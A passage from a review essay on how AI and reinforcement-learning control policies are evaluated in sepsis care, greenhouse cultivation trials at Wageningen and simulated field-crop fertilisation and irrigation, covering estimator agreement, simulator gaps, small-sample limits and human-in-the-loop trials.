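Many researchers now report results from two or more estimators. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) tests a language-model policy on the records of 500 patients from MIMIC-III, the AI Clinician's training database. It uses one estimator based on importance weights and another based on a learned prediction of reward. Because the two fail in different ways, the paper treats agreement between them as more informative than either alone. Zhao is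 more cautious because estimators share assumptions. If the doctors acted on information missing from the database, both estimates can be wrong in the same direction. Agreement is therefore reasonable evidence against a statistical accident but almost no evidence against confounding.

The claims have become more careful since 2018. *ClinSDT* (2026), another recent sepsis model, warns that a higher score means a better estimate under its own forecasting model, "not independently observed patient improvement". Zhao recommends that developers follow a good retrospective score with tests on subgroups and under altered assumptions, then prospective studies.

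Testing a model on subgroups of patients can reveal weaknesses that its overall score doesn't show. Sivaraman and colleagues trained a model on 21,065 patients and used importance weighting to estimate its value on 6,928 others. Overall, it scored 2.97 points higher than the doctors (95% interval 1.22 to 4.61). But it scored 2.98 points lower than the doctors for patients with abnormal readings in several organ systems, and 1.43 points lower where the range of plausible treatments was wide. Neither deficit was statistically distinguishable from zero, but in both groups, where doctors would most want advice, the model did significantly worse relative to the doctors than it did with other patients.

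### What doctors do with the advice

Importance weighting estimates what would happen if doctors followed every recommendation. In practice, a doctor would accept some, change others and ignore the rest, so the patient's treatment would depend on both the AI and the doctor. Researchers can study how the two work together through experiments with doctors, without risk to patients.

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Human Safety Net*, put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. Three of the AI Clinician's developers were on the research team. Each doctor treated six sepsis patients and received AI advice on each. In two cases the advice was deliberately unsafe, recommending a sudden large overdose or underdose. The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% if requests for a senior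 colleague's opinion count. They also stopped 29% of the safe ones.

The first doctor failed to stop about one unsafe recommendation in six. The figure could be higher on a real ward, because the researchers designed the errors to look wrong to most clinicians, and a confounded policy may make subtler ones. Showing doctors an explanation, the usual safeguard, did not seem to help, since eye-tracking glasses showed that they looked at the explanations no more often when the advice was unsafe. When the "nurse" argued with them about an unsafe recommendation, 36 of the 38 doctors kept to their decision, but two junior doctors accepted the recommendation.

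Sivaraman and colleagues tested less obvious errors. In late 2025, they gave 228 physicians up to six complex cases each and showed advice from their model on all but one. Five sepsis experts had already rated every possible treatment. Chance decided which form of advice each physician saw:

| Advice shown | Physicians' choices rated optimal | If they had always followed the advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
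| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| None | 47.1% | – |

The single recommendation was poor more often than not, but physicians who saw it did far better than they would have by following it every time. When it was poor, they often chose a treatment one step away from it on the grid of doses, and those choices were much more likely to be optimal than ones further away. Some said that disagreeing with the model had made them think harder about the patient. But physicians who saw the recommendation also chose that exact treatment more often than unaided physicians did, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the recommendation was poor.

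None of the three forms produced a statistically significant change from unaided decisions. This is encouraging about harm but leaves the benefit uncertain. The physicians also spent less than two minutes on each written case, and the study relied on expert opinion rather than patient survival. Still, a retrospective score for this model would have missed most of what happened, because the physicians neither simply followed the advice nor ignored it.

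Results can differ again at the bedside. Festor and colleagues mention an alert system for acute kidney injury that performed well on past records but made outcomes worse once hospitals used it. Britain's National Institute for Health Research supported the simulated-ward study through a project it funded, "Validation of a machine learning tool for optimal sepsis treatment".

Zhao's sequence for moving to real patients begins with silent deployment, in which the software makes recommendations on live data that the treating doctors do not see. A few weeks of this would show how often inputs are missing or late and how often the policy disagrees with the doctors, at no risk to anyone. The next steps are limited use as an adviser and then a controlled trial. A trial that randomly assigns individual patients to care with or without the advice would need about 13,000 patients to have an 80% chance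 of detecting a fall in deaths from 22% to 20%.

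## Greenhouse crops: algorithms that ran real compartments

When a greenhouse controller fails, the grower may lose a crop, but no one is killed. Researchers can therefore let greenhouse software run for months while its developers have no access to it, which they can't do with a sepsis policy. The best-documented tests of this kind took place in the research greenhouses of Wageningen University & Research in Bleiswijk, the Netherlands. Since 2018, teams have competed to grow a crop there by remote control in the Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge.

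### What a greenhouse controller sets

In the 2024 challenge, each algorithm chose twelve settings. Ten controlled the climate and watering: the temperatures at which the heating came on and the windows opened, minimum values for the pipe temperature and the window opening, targets for humidity and carbon dioxide, the brightness of the lamps, the positions of two screens, and the interval between waterings. The other two were the spacing of the plants and the harvest date. The settings affect one another. Opening the windows, for example, dries the air but also lets out heat and the carbon dioxide that plants need to grow.

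The air is easier to model than the crop because most of what happens to it is physics. In the accounts for the 2024 trial, the heat from the pipes, in watts per square metre of floor, was

P = 2 × (pipe temperature − air temperature).

Pipes at 50 °C in air at 20 °C therefore supply 60 watts. Kaspro, Wageningen's climate simulator, uses energy balances like this. Thermometer feedback can correct its remaining temperature errors.

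No simple equation describes how a crop turns light into fruit. Growers and modellers often use a single number, the light use efficiency, which is the weight of fruit per mole of light (about 6 × 10²³ photons). In 2024, it ranged from 7.0 to 10.7 g per mole for one tomato variety grown in six compartments of the same building. *Autonomous Greenhouse Cultivation of Dwarf Tomato* attributes the highest figure to dense planting, but can only suggest that a shortage of carbon dioxide or water caused the lowest. Crop measurements are also scarce. The climate sensors reported every five minutes, but weighing the fruit meant stripping six plants per compartment, which staff did on three dates before the harvest.

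### Cucumber, cherry tomato and lettuce

The first challenge ran from August to December 2018. *Remote control of greenhouse cucumber production with artificial intelligence* (Hemming, Righini and colleagues, 2020) describes how five teams each used their own algorithms to run a 96 m² compartment of cucumbers, while three commercial growers ran a sixth compartment by hand. Real training data were scarce, so the organisers generated artificial data with Kaspro and a cucumber model called Intkam. Workers did all the pruning and picking, and the teams sent them pruning instructions each week. Net profit counted for 50% of the score, a jury's opinion of the algorithm for 30%, and efficient use of resources for 20%.

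One of the five teams, Sonoma, made more profit than the growers. Its algorithm gave the crop more light from the start. It used more electricity per kilogram of cucumbers than the growers did (3.59 kWh against 3.02) but less heat (2.49 kWh against 3.20). The growers got more fruit from each unit of light for almost the whole season, which Hemming and colleagues attribute to the growers' pruning. The deep_greens team's compartment started well, but in October a fault in its remote connection reduced the watering, and its harvest never caught up.

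The second challenge, in 2020, used cherry tomatoes on tall vines. *Autonomous Greenhouse Cultivation of Dwarf Tomato* cites the challenge as evidence that algorithms can outperform experienced growers when the goal is clearly defined.

The third Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge, on lettuce in 2022, required fully autonomous control. Urban Ag News' *Familiar face leads ‘Team Koala’ to win the Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge* explains that five teams tried their algorithms on a practice crop in February and March, then put them on a locked server for the real crop in May and June, when they needed permission even to fix a bug. HortiDaily's *Focus on crop temperature brings victory to Koala in Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge* reported that Team Koala won on net profit without using LED lighting, and also saved on heat and carbon dioxide.

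With one compartment per team, nobody can tell whether a team did well because of its strategy, its compartment or luck. If all six compartments in 2018 had been equally good and chance alone had ranked them, there would still have been a five-in-six chance that at least one of the five algorithms beat the growers. Measuring more plants in each compartment doesn't help, because plants that share the same air, water and software are affected by the same chance events. The organisers would have had to run the same algorithm in two or more compartments to find out how much results vary by chance.

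A single compartment can show that something is possible. Sonoma's harvest proved that an algorithm could choose the climate for a cucumber crop for four months without ruining it, which simulations in Kaspro alone could not have shown. Repeated success is stronger evidence, because two wins are less likely than one to be luck, and Koala's leader had led a winning team before, with a different crop.

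### Dwarf tomatoes, autumn 2024

The fourth challenge used a dwarf cherry tomato that grows in a pot and gives all its fruit in one harvest. Growers had little experience with it, and the teams had little data. The organisers supplied a version of Kaspro adjusted to these compartments, a crop model, and measurements from one earlier crop they had grown in a single compartment under several lighting regimes. Unlike the lettuce teams, the tomato teams had no full practice crop.

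The teams could test their controls from 15 August 2024. The plants went in on 3 September, and the teams could adjust their algorithms until 15 September. After that, they had no access to their software and could only watch a public dashboard. Five of the six algorithms came from competing teams, and the sixth, the "Reference", came from the organisers. Human growers ran none of the compartments, so the trial can't show whether the algorithms would have beaten them.

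The teams were trying to maximise profit per square metre per day, which works out as

profit = (G − C) × n / D,

where G is the value of a pot at harvest minus €0.75 for the plant and pot, C is the cost of growing it, n is the average number of pots per square metre, and D is the number of days. If less than a third of the fruit was red, the pot was worth nothing. Otherwise the price rose with the weight of ripe fruit, up to 150 g, and with the share of dry matter, a sign of quality.

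| Algorithm | Ripe fruit per pot | G | C | Pots per m² | Days | Profit per m² per day | Yield per m² per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IDEAS | 219 g | €1.05 | €0.44 | 39.7 | 70 | €0.34 | 45 kg |
| MuGrow | 252 g | €1.11 | €0.74 | 33.1 | 70 | €0.18 | 44 kg |
| Trigger | 268 g | €1.05 | €0.73 | 33.4 | 80 | €0.13 | 41 kg |
| Reference | 275 g | €1.05 | €0.67 | 25.3 | 74 | €0.13 | 35 kg |
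| Agrifusion | 258 g | €1.09 | €0.72 | 25.0 | 78 | €0.12 | 30 kg |
| Tomatonuts | 283 g | €1.05 | €0.91 | 23.0 | 80 | €0.04 | 32 kg |

All six made a profit, and IDEAS, a team from Zhejiang University in China, made almost twice as much as the runner-up. The difference came mainly from spacing. Growers normally move pots apart as the leaves begin to overlap, but the IDEAS algorithm kept them close together until 20 October. Its pots held the least fruit, but fruit beyond 150 g per pot did not raise the price, and all its pots exceeded that weight, so they sold for as much as Tomatonuts' much heavier pots. IDEAS spent about €17.50 per square metre over the crop, close to the Reference's €17. At the Reference's spacing, with the same costs and value per pot, IDEAS would have made a profit of about 13 cents, the same as the Reference.

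The yearly yields were calculated by scaling a single autumn crop up to 365 days. The best, 45 kg, is well above the 30 kg that commercial growers typically get from cherry tomatoes on tall vines under lamps. However, the calculation assumes that a new crop starts the day the previous one is harvested, and that crops yield as much in every season. It also uses data from 50 plants in the middle of each compartment, where conditions may be better than at the edges.

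In hindsight, every algorithm harvested too late, by 5 to 11 days. The researchers estimated these delays by drawing straight lines between the few fruit measurements, so they are approximate. An earlier harvest would have added about 6 cents to IDEAS's daily profit and 9 cents to MuGrow's, more than the 6 cents that separated second place from fifth.

Some delay made sense, because a crop harvested too early could be worth nothing, while each extra day cost only a little. But at least 76% of the fruit was red in every compartment, when the rule required only a third. The more likely reason for so long a delay is the lack of ripeness data for the lower fruit. Lettuce had been easier to time because its weight shows when it is ready. Staff also noticed that fruit had started to fall off because of the wait, which a camera above the plants could easily miss.

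### What the profit formula left out

Shops sell this tomato as an ornamental pot plant whose fruit ripens at home. The organisers knew of no unambiguous way to score a plant's looks from images or weight, so their formula rewarded ripe fruit instead. They were also considering a possible future use of the plant, growing tomatoes for robots to pick. The formula is reasonable for that use, but it rewarded the wrong plants for the existing market. Crowding made the stems long and thin, the lower leaves turned yellow in several compartments, and many plants became top-heavy. Those in the IDEAS compartment stayed upright partly by leaning on each other.

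Staff found it difficult to move the IDEAS pots apart in October because the plants had grown into one another. In the accounts, each change of spacing cost €1.50 per square metre per year however tangled the plants were, so an algorithm incurred no penalty for making this work harder.

The formula did not account for pests either. Wageningen University & Research's *Winner of the 4th Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge announced* (2025) reports that teams could earn separate bonus points for choosing biological pest controls each week, such as natural enemies to release against whitefly. People made these choices, which had little effect on the ranking.

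Crop health is harder to price. A vigorous plant is worth most when there is a heatwave, a disease or a blocked water pipe, which may never happen in a mild ten-week trial. If an algorithm maximises profit over such a trial, spare vigour counts as a cost. The formula also omitted harvest labour, transport, insurance and changes in the price of energy. A grower can add those from the accounts, but nobody yet knows what value to enter for resilience.

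### How autonomous were they?

The software ran for more than two months without crashing, even though data sometimes arrived late or sensors lost their connection. The teams had prepared simple fallbacks, such as sending the climate computer its settings for the next few days so that it could keep working if the connection dropped briefly. A similar precaution might have saved deep_greens in 2018.

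Trigger's irrigation failed in a different way. Its algorithm decided when to water by weighing pots on a scale, and the team had told staff in advance how many pots to put on it at each spacing. The measured weight rises both when the soil gets wetter and when someone adds a pot. This arrangement caused the algorithm to stop watering completely until the organisers allowed the team to step in. A fallback for missing data would not have helped if the scale was still sending plausible numbers, but a check against the moisture sensors in three of the pots might have, as might a rule that the plants must get some water every day.

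People also moved two harvests to earlier dates. Trigger's team said its vision software had misread the reds in the camera image. The Tomatonuts team feared damage from whiteflies and harvested about ten days earlier than its algorithm had scheduled, although the organisers' pest experts did not think the infestation was risky. The algorithm had no data from pest inspections, so the organisers allowed the change. The researchers calculated that even this earlier harvest was too late, so the algorithm's date would have been worse. The profits in the table exclude the contest's penalty of 10 cents per pot for interventions. One penalty would have cut Trigger's daily profit from 13 cents to about 9, and Tomatonuts' from 4 to about 1.

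Much of the other work remained human:

| Task | Who decided | Who did it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Climate, light and watering | Algorithm | Automatic equipment |
| Plant nutrients | Organisers, with one fixed recipe | Automatic mixing unit |
| Spacing and harvest | Algorithm, apart from the two changed dates | Staff |
| Pest control | People | Staff |
| Inspection and repairs | People | Staff |

Staff carried the pots, but this matters little because machines for moving pots already exist. Their inspections matter more, because they regularly walked through the greenhouse and fixed equipment when they noticed a fault or odd data. The trial therefore tested the algorithms together with attentive experts, and nobody recorded how many problems those experts prevented. The organisers allowed interventions during the season only when a whole crop was in danger or an outside cause was to blame.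 If Trigger's dry pots count as a lost crop, the 95% upper bound on the loss rate is 58%, compared with 39% for no losses in six crops.

Silke Hemming, who leads Wageningen University & Research's *Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge*, said in January 2025 that no commercial grower had yet handed a whole crop to an algorithm, although some had automated parts of the job, such as temperature control. The university has announced a fifth edition of the challenge for 2026.

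### A digital twin against experienced growers

From January to May 2023, Wageningen ran a trial that did include human growers. *AGROS*, by Dieleman, Petropoulou and colleagues, describes three identical 96 m² compartments growing the same cucumber variety as in 2018. A digital twin ran the first, a reinforcement-learning controller ran the second, and a staff member ran the third with advice from a group of cultivation experts.

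The twin combined Kaspro with the Intkam crop model. Each day it simulated several strategies and chose the one with the best balance between costs and expected cucumber yield over the next two weeks. It controlled climate and watering, and set the number of young fruits for workers to remove.

The RL controller had learned from millions of simulations. It controlled only heat, light, screens and carbon dioxide, and its inputs were the weather and the greenhouse climate, with no measurements of the plants. For the first three weeks, until the first fruits had set, its compartment copied the growers' settings. Its success is therefore little evidence of how it would handle young plants.

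| | Growers | RL controller | Digital twin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fruit per mole of light | 24.5 g | 22.2 g | 20.1 g |
| Rank by profit | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The growers spent the most on energy and still made the most profit, because their crop was the most productive. They aimed for strong plants early on and expected the harvest to repay the cost. Experts find crops hard to predict too. The growers planned for 94 cucumbers per square metre and harvested 119.5, or 27% more, although Future Farming's *Trial confirms feasibility of autonomous control in greenhouses* (2023) reported that the harvest closely matched the plan.

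With three compartments, the growers had a one-in-three chance of coming first by luck. Prices also influenced the result. Dieleman, Elings and colleagues fixed them in late 2022, when energy was extremely expensive, and then set a high price for cucumbers because no greenhouse could otherwise have made money (*Autonomous greenhouse climate and crop control in high wire cucumber*). A lower cucumber price would have favoured the twin, which spent the least. The growers beat two algorithms in 2023, but an algorithm had beaten the growers with the same variety in 2018. Season, lamps and prices all differed between the trials, so neither settles whether growers or algorithms are better in general.

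The RL result is still encouraging for training controllers in simulation. The controller let the temperature vary much more than the growers did, and the plants coped and produced well. Kaspro and Intkam were evidently accurate enough for the software to learn a usable climate strategy for cucumbers from scratch.

### What updating could not repair

Staff recorded by hand how fast new leaves appeared and how much fruit the plants produced, because the researchers did not want a broken sensor to spoil the trial. The twin used these figures to adjust its model. For example, if the harvest was smaller than predicted, it lowered the curve that relates photosynthesis to light, temperature and carbon dioxide. Every five minutes, the twin used this curve to compare the cost of adding carbon dioxide with the value of the extra growth.

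Lighting shows the limits of this approach. One mole of light from the lamps took 0.11 kWh, which cost 3.3 cents off-peak and 4.4 cents at peak times. The twin's designers assumed, based on earlier crops, that a mole would produce 21 g of cucumber, worth 3.6 cents. The growers assumed 25 g, worth 4.3 cents. Off-peak lighting was profitable under both assumptions. At peak times, the growers expected to nearly break even and left the lamps on to keep conditions stable, while the twin ran them at half power for many hours.

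The twin's crop then produced 20.1 g per mole, which seemed to confirm the low assumption, so nobody changed the lighting plan. But the growers next door were getting 24.5 g from the same variety. The twin had data only from its own crop, which couldn't show how productive the plants could be under different management. Hospital records have the same gap for treatments that doctors rarely choose.

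Dieleman and colleagues don't know why the twin's crop was less productive, but suspect the temperature. To save money, the twin kept the greenhouse cooler on days when heating was expensive and compensated a day or two later. The RL controller's temperatures also varied widely, and its light use efficiency was also lower than the growers'. If such swings slow a real cucumber plant more than a simulated one, the model is missing a process. Updating would then hide the fault by lowering the twin's photosynthesis curve to match the poor harvest. This would reduce the calculated value of light and carbon dioxide, so the twin would supply less of them while continuing the temperature swings that had reduced the harvest.

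A second possible cause is the two-week horizon. Money spent on a strong young plant may pay back over months, so a controller that considers only the next two weeks' cucumber harvest will tend to spend too little. More accurate measurements would not change that, because the horizon is part of the controller's goal. Dieleman and colleagues call for more research on long-term effects for both controllers. They add that the models lack detailed descriptions of nutrients, fruit quality, pests and disease, so the twin has no variables that measurements of these could update.

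The twin's advantage is that people can read its rules. For example, it closed the screens when sunlight (in W/m²) fell below 125 − 8.3 × the outdoor temperature (in °C). That threshold is 125 W/m² at 0 °C and 42 W/m² at 10 °C. A grower who disagrees can point to the number that looks wrong, which is impossible with the RL controller's neural network.

Wageningen University & Research repeated the comparison from January to May 2026, with new cameras to measure the plants. The university's *AGROS II* reports that the twin controlled climate and watering effectively and that the growers' production matched their plan. It does not give profits or any result for the AI algorithm. In a trial planned for 2027, a twin will advise growers, who will stay in control.

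### Growers in the loop

In the 2026 trial, the growers judged their crop from a dashboard before going into the greenhouse to check. Wageningen University & Research's *AGROS II takes autonomous growing to the next level* (2026) explains that when growers change their minds after seeing the plants, they say which observation made the difference so that the researchers can adjust the dashboard. This is an easy way to find out what the sensors miss without risking a crop.

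Other researchers want growers to help train the controller. *Grower-in-the-Loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Greenhouse Climate Control* (Xiao, Lan and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways of doing this on a simulated winter lettuce crop. The growers were also simulated, and gave advice that favoured immediate growth over final profit, as cautious growers often do.

The most successful method, policy shaping, uses the grower's advice to change the odds of each action during training. For example, the controller might give a 60% probability to raising the temperature and 40% to leaving it alone, while the grower's advice gives 20% and 80%. Multiplying the two probabilities for each action and rescaling the results gives 27% and 73%. The controller uses these blended odds a fifth of the time at first, and less often as training goes on. Profit was 8.4% higher than without advice.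 A related method, which sometimes replaced the controller's action with the one it predicted the grower would rate highest, raised profit by 6.8%. Adding the grower's ratings directly to the reward cut profit by 9.4%, because the controller then learned to satisfy a grower whose goal was not profit.

The reported gains are probably too high, because Xiao and colleagues tried several weights for the advice and reported the ones that did best in the test. The simulated grower also had to advise on about 400,000 hourly decisions, which would take a person more than 1,100 hours at ten seconds each. To reduce this work, the researchers trained a network to predict the advice from fewer answers, but they measured only how well it predicted, not its effect on profit. The grower has no part in running the finished controller, because the weight of the advice falls to zero before training ends.

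### Commercial products and a tomato plant called Sol

Companies already sell AI to greenhouse growers. *Can computers grow better crops?* (Holmes, 2026) reports that more than 50 growers in 13 countries use the platform of Hexafarms, a Berlin company that combines sensors with machine learning to help growers adjust their growing conditions. This shows demand, but determining whether the platform raises profit requires a comparison with similar greenhouses that don't use it.

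General-purpose chatbots have spread faster. Nieuwe Oogst's *Teler, adviseur en AI werken samen aan teeltresultaat* (2026) reports that at least 95% of the audience at a Dutch event on greenhouse digitalisation in September 2026 raised their hands when asked who used AI. They mostly used Copilot, ChatGPT and Claude. Attendees at such an event are likely to be keen on technology, and asking a chatbot for advice is very different from letting it control the vents.

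Developer Martin DeVido connected Anthropic's language model Claude to sensors and equipment around a single tomato plant named Sol. Claude adjusted the water, temperature, airflow and light for 100 days, and the plant produced eight ripe tomatoes, according to ING's *AI monthly AI green thumb raises bigger questions for agriculture*. The system checked the plant every 15 to 30 minutes, or roughly 5,000 to 10,000 times. Because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, the software repeatedly condensed the growing log of readings and decisions.

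Anthropic's *Claude and Sol the trophy tomato* (2026), which announces a talk by DeVido, mentions a crash on day 30 and a "guardian daemon", a background program for recovering from failures. Vedhathiri, in *AI Kept a Tomato Plant Alive Without Human Support*, also describes a hardware failure that shut the system down. The plant survived, so the recovery arrangements deserve as much attention as Claude's decisions, even though DeVido, writing as d33v33d0 in *CLAUDE + SOL*, says there was "No human backup. No safety net."

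The experiment is weak evidence about language models because it had one plant and no comparison, and the detailed account comes from the person who built it. With one survivor in one attempt, the upper 95% confidence bound on the failure rate is 95%. A second plant on a cheap timer and thermostat would have shown whether Claude added anything. DeVido has since built a larger system in Boise, Idaho, where Claude uses soil moisture, leaf temperature and a camera to decide how much to water tomato plants. Semafor's *Claude grows tomatoes and crypto pays for it* notes that DeVido still plants the seedlings.

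## Open-field crops: policies trained on crop models

A greenhouse grower can heat the air, but a wheat farmer mostly controls when to sow and spray, and how much fertiliser and water to apply. The harvest comes once a year. *Optimizing Irrigation Efficiency using Deep Reinforcement Learning in the Field* (Ding, 2023) describes a learned irrigation controller for Californian almond trees that would have taken 384 years to train in a real orchard at one decision a day. Researchers therefore train field-crop policies on crop models, which agronomists originally built to predict yields.

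### How a crop model grows a crop

DSSAT and WOFOST, two widely used crop models, simulate a crop one day at a time. For each day, they use the temperature, sunshine and rain to update a long list of numbers that describe the plants and soil.

A crop model times development by adding up daily temperatures. The crop flowers when the sum reaches one set value and ripens when it reaches another. In simple models, the share of light the leaves catch is 1 − e^(−kL), where L is the leaf area above each square metre of ground and k is about 0.6 for wheat. With L = 3, the crop catches 83% of the light. The model turns this light into new plant matter, reduces the amount if water or nitrogen is short, and divides it among roots, leaves, stems and grain. Larger leaves catch more light the next day, so an early shortage can affect the whole season. The model also tracks water in the soil, adding rain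 and irrigation and subtracting evaporation, plant use, drainage and runoff. It tracks nitrogen in a similar way.

Crop models usually leave out weeds, pests and diseases unless the user adds them. They also treat a field as uniform, though Ding mentions a 60-acre orchard with ten soil types. Some of the chemistry is missing too. DSSAT does not directly simulate nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas that fertilised soil gives off, so Wang, Xiao and colleagues trained a separate model to predict it (*Reinforcement Learning-Based Agricultural Fertilization and Irrigation Considering N2O Emissions*, 2025).

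An optimiser can find such gaps. *Optimizing Crop Management with Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) trained a policy on DSSAT with a reward in which nitrogen cost nothing. The policy gave a maize crop in Florida 19,920 kg of nitrogen per hectare, 55 times the recommended amount. The simulated crop yielded slightly more than one grown by the official guide, although that much fertiliser would kill real maize.

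### A nitrogen policy for Dutch wheat

Nitrogen raises wheat yields, but the surplus pollutes water and air. In *Nitrogen management with reinforcement learning and crop growth models*, Kallenberg, Overweg and colleagues (2023) trained a policy to balance yield against pollution. They used CropGym, software that connects RL algorithms to crop models. The crop model was LINTUL-3, which other researchers had calibrated for Dutch winter wheat.

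Once a week, the policy receives 12 numbers, nine about the crop and three about the week's weather. It then applies 0, 20 or 40 kg of nitrogen per hectare. The weekly reward is

r = (G − G₀) − 10N,

where G is the weight of grain the crop gained that week, G₀ is what an unfertilised crop gained in the same weather, and N is the nitrogen applied, all in grams per square metre. A kilogram of nitrogen must therefore produce at least 10 kg of extra grain to be worth applying. At market prices, 2 kg would have been enough, and the difference stands for environmental damage.

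Training used weather from the odd years between 1990 and 2022 at three Dutch locations. It ran for 400,000 steps, or about 13,000 seasons with about 30 weekly decisions in each. But those seasons reused the same 16 years of weather, from locations within about 130 km of each other.

The test compared the learned policy with two baselines in the even years at one of the three locations. "Standard practice" applied the same total nitrogen every year, set to the amount that had worked best in the training years. "Ceres" was given each season's weather in advance and applied the best amount for it, which sets an upper limit for any policy. The learned policy came close to Ceres in most years. Its median reward was competitive with standard practice, and it used more nitrogen to get a higher yield. In the dry years 2006 and 2010, the best choice was to apply no nitrogen, but both the learned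 policy and standard practice applied some and lost reward.

The policy typically fertilised seven times, while Dutch farmers usually fertilise three times. The reward does not penalise the four extra tractor passes. Kallenberg and colleagues also disclose a flaw in LINTUL-3, which removes a fixed share of the fertiliser whatever the weather and leaves the rest available to the crop all season. In a real field, heavy rain can wash nitrogen below the roots. The model therefore makes it too easy to decide when to fertilise, and that decision is a main reason for wanting an adaptive policy.

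### New weather, same equations

Testing the policy on years left out of its training shows that it did not simply memorise the weather. Kallenberg and colleagues also tested it, without retraining, on weather from a warmer and drier place in France, where it remained competitive with standard practice but again used too much nitrogen in dry years.

Only the weather changed in the French test, so it doesn't show how the policy would perform with French soils or wheat varieties. If LINTUL-3 exaggerates how much grain a late dose of nitrogen adds, it does so in every year and in both countries, so the policy will learn to give late doses and will score well for them in the test. Kallenberg and colleagues accept that it is an open question how well their results would transfer to real fields. The same limit applies to *Deep reinforcement learning for irrigation scheduling using high-dimensional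 sensor feedback* (2023). Saikai, Peake and Chenu trained a wheat irrigation policy on the years 1981–2010 and tested it on 2011–2020, all inside the crop model APSIM, where it beat the conventional rule.

Some studies use less varied weather. Tao and colleagues used one simulated season at each of two sites, Florida in 1982 and Zaragoza, Spain, in 1995. When the rain always falls on the same days, a policy can succeed by memorizing when to act. *The New Agronomists* (Wu, Lai and colleagues, 2024) used the same two seasons to test a policy built on a language model and reported over 49% more profit than the baseline. Neither study shows how its policy would perform in a different year.

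Field records do not validate a policy if they are used only to calibrate or run the simulator. *NDRL* (2025) calibrated DSSAT with cotton data from 2023 and 2024, but its policy's gains are simulated. *Mimir* (2026), which tests language-model agents on irrigation, replays growers' recorded irrigation in the same software that scores the agents. It rightly warns that this does not compare the agents' results with the yields growers actually got.

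### Using only what a farmer can measure

A crop model computes exact values for many things that farmers don't know. In *WOFOSTGym* (Solow, Saisubramanian and Fern, 2025), a training environment built on WOFOST, the full state has 203 crop and soil variables and seven weather variables. Most of these cannot be observed directly on a farm, so a policy that needs the day's nitrate leaching as an input cannot run there, even if it scores well in simulation.

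Tao and colleagues first trained an "expert" policy with access to the simulator's hidden variables, including leaching and nitrogen uptake. They then recorded its decisions and trained a second network to reproduce them from inputs a farmer can obtain, such as weather, soil moisture and growth stage. Every policy they had trained with RL directly on these inputs ended up applying no water or fertiliser.

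| | Nitrogen (kg/ha) | Water (L/m²) | Yield (t/ha) | Profit ($/ha) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Florida: official guide | 360 | 394 | 10.8 | 984 |
| Florida: expert | 200 | 120 | 10.9 | 1,425 |
| Florida: imitator | 200 | 138 | 10.9 | 1,408 |
| Zaragoza: farmers' practice | 250 | 752 | 11.0 | 712 |
| Zaragoza: expert | 240 | 330 | 10.5 | 1,103 |
| Zaragoza: imitator | 240 | 336 | 10.6 | 1,123 |

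The imitator performed almost as well as the expert, but imitation is easy over a single season. Over many seasons, two fields could look identical to the farmer but have different amounts of nitrogen left in the soil. The expert, which has access to those amounts, would treat the fields differently, while the imitator, limited to what the farmer can observe, would have to compromise between the two treatments.

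Tao and colleagues also added realistic errors to the Florida imitator's inputs. Average profit fell to $1,185, still above the guide's $984, but the standard deviation was about $420, so some runs must have earned far less than the guide. Errors of 2 °C in temperature cut profit by 14%, while errors in soil moisture barely changed it. A policy that decides when to irrigate should depend on soil moisture, so this may be another sign that it had learned a fixed schedule.

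Policies can work with limited information in other ways. Wang, Xiao and colleagues gave their policy a memory of past observations and trained it on randomly generated weather. *To Measure or Not* (2025) lets the policy choose when to measure the crop and charges it for each measurement, so that it learns when a sample is worth the cost.

### Tests in real fields

Very few learned controllers have been tested in a field, and the tests have been small. Ding ran the almond controller for 15 days on six trees in two raised beds. It used up to 9.52% less water than a common method that replaces the water lost since the last irrigation. The trees stayed healthy, but 15 days is too short to measure a harvest. The review *Integrated strategies for enhanced drought tolerance in tomato* describes a 56-day test in which an RL policy used 55% less water than manual irrigation.

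Kallenberg, Baja and colleagues (2025), in *Interoperable agricultural digital twins with reinforcement learning intelligence*, describe a digital twin of a wheat field that adjusts four parameters of the WOFOST crop model to match measured leaf area and growth stage, then passes its state to a reinforcement learning policy. In one example, the policy advised three nitrogen doses of 60, 80 and 60 kg. WUR's *AI in farming is useful for looking ahead 50 years* (2025) announced wheat trials in Lithuania for April 2025, after a test in Spain that had not yet produced results.

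Longer tests have used machine learning for prediction and a separate step to turn the predictions into decisions. *Optimization of water-saving irrigation decision using dynamic spatiotemporal graph neural networks* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used a neural network to forecast soil moisture and schedule irrigation on three farms in the American Midwest. Over two seasons, the farms used 12.3–15.7% less water than under conventional irrigation and yielded 3.5–4.2% more. The researchers call these gains preliminary.

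The most detailed evidence comes from winter wheat in England. *Grower-in-the-loop AI for Deployable Precision Fertilisation in Sustainable Agriculture* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared nitrogen recommendations based on a learned model with agronomists' standard practice over three seasons, with four to six plots per treatment at each site. The model predicts how yield will respond to nitrogen, and a formula then calculates the most profitable amount.

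| Season | Sites | Nitrogen compared with standard practice | Yield | Grain protein |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023–24, earlier model | 3 | 18% more | No gain, and significantly lower at one site | No significance test |
| 2024–25, fixed plan | 5 | 38% and 18% less at the two commercial sites | No significant difference | Lower at all five, significantly at four |
| 2025–26, plan adjusted in season | 2 | 24% and 12.5% less | No significant difference | No significant difference |

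If the trial had ended after the first season, the method would have been rejected, and measuring only yield would have missed the protein loss in the second. In the third season, wheat at one site averaged 13.33% protein under standard practice and 12.90% under the recommendation. The difference was not statistically significant, but millers typically require 13%, so it could still cost the farmer the higher price for milling wheat.

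In the third season, the language model Gemini 3 Pro revised the plan when growers reported a problem, and an agronomist checked each revision. Of the 18 requests or errors logged, 17 concerned practical constraints such as waterlogged soil, machinery, budgets and protein targets, rather than the predicted response to nitrogen. In CropGym, the simulated field is never too wet for a tractor, so the wheat policy can fertilise in any week.

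### How many plots, and how many seasons

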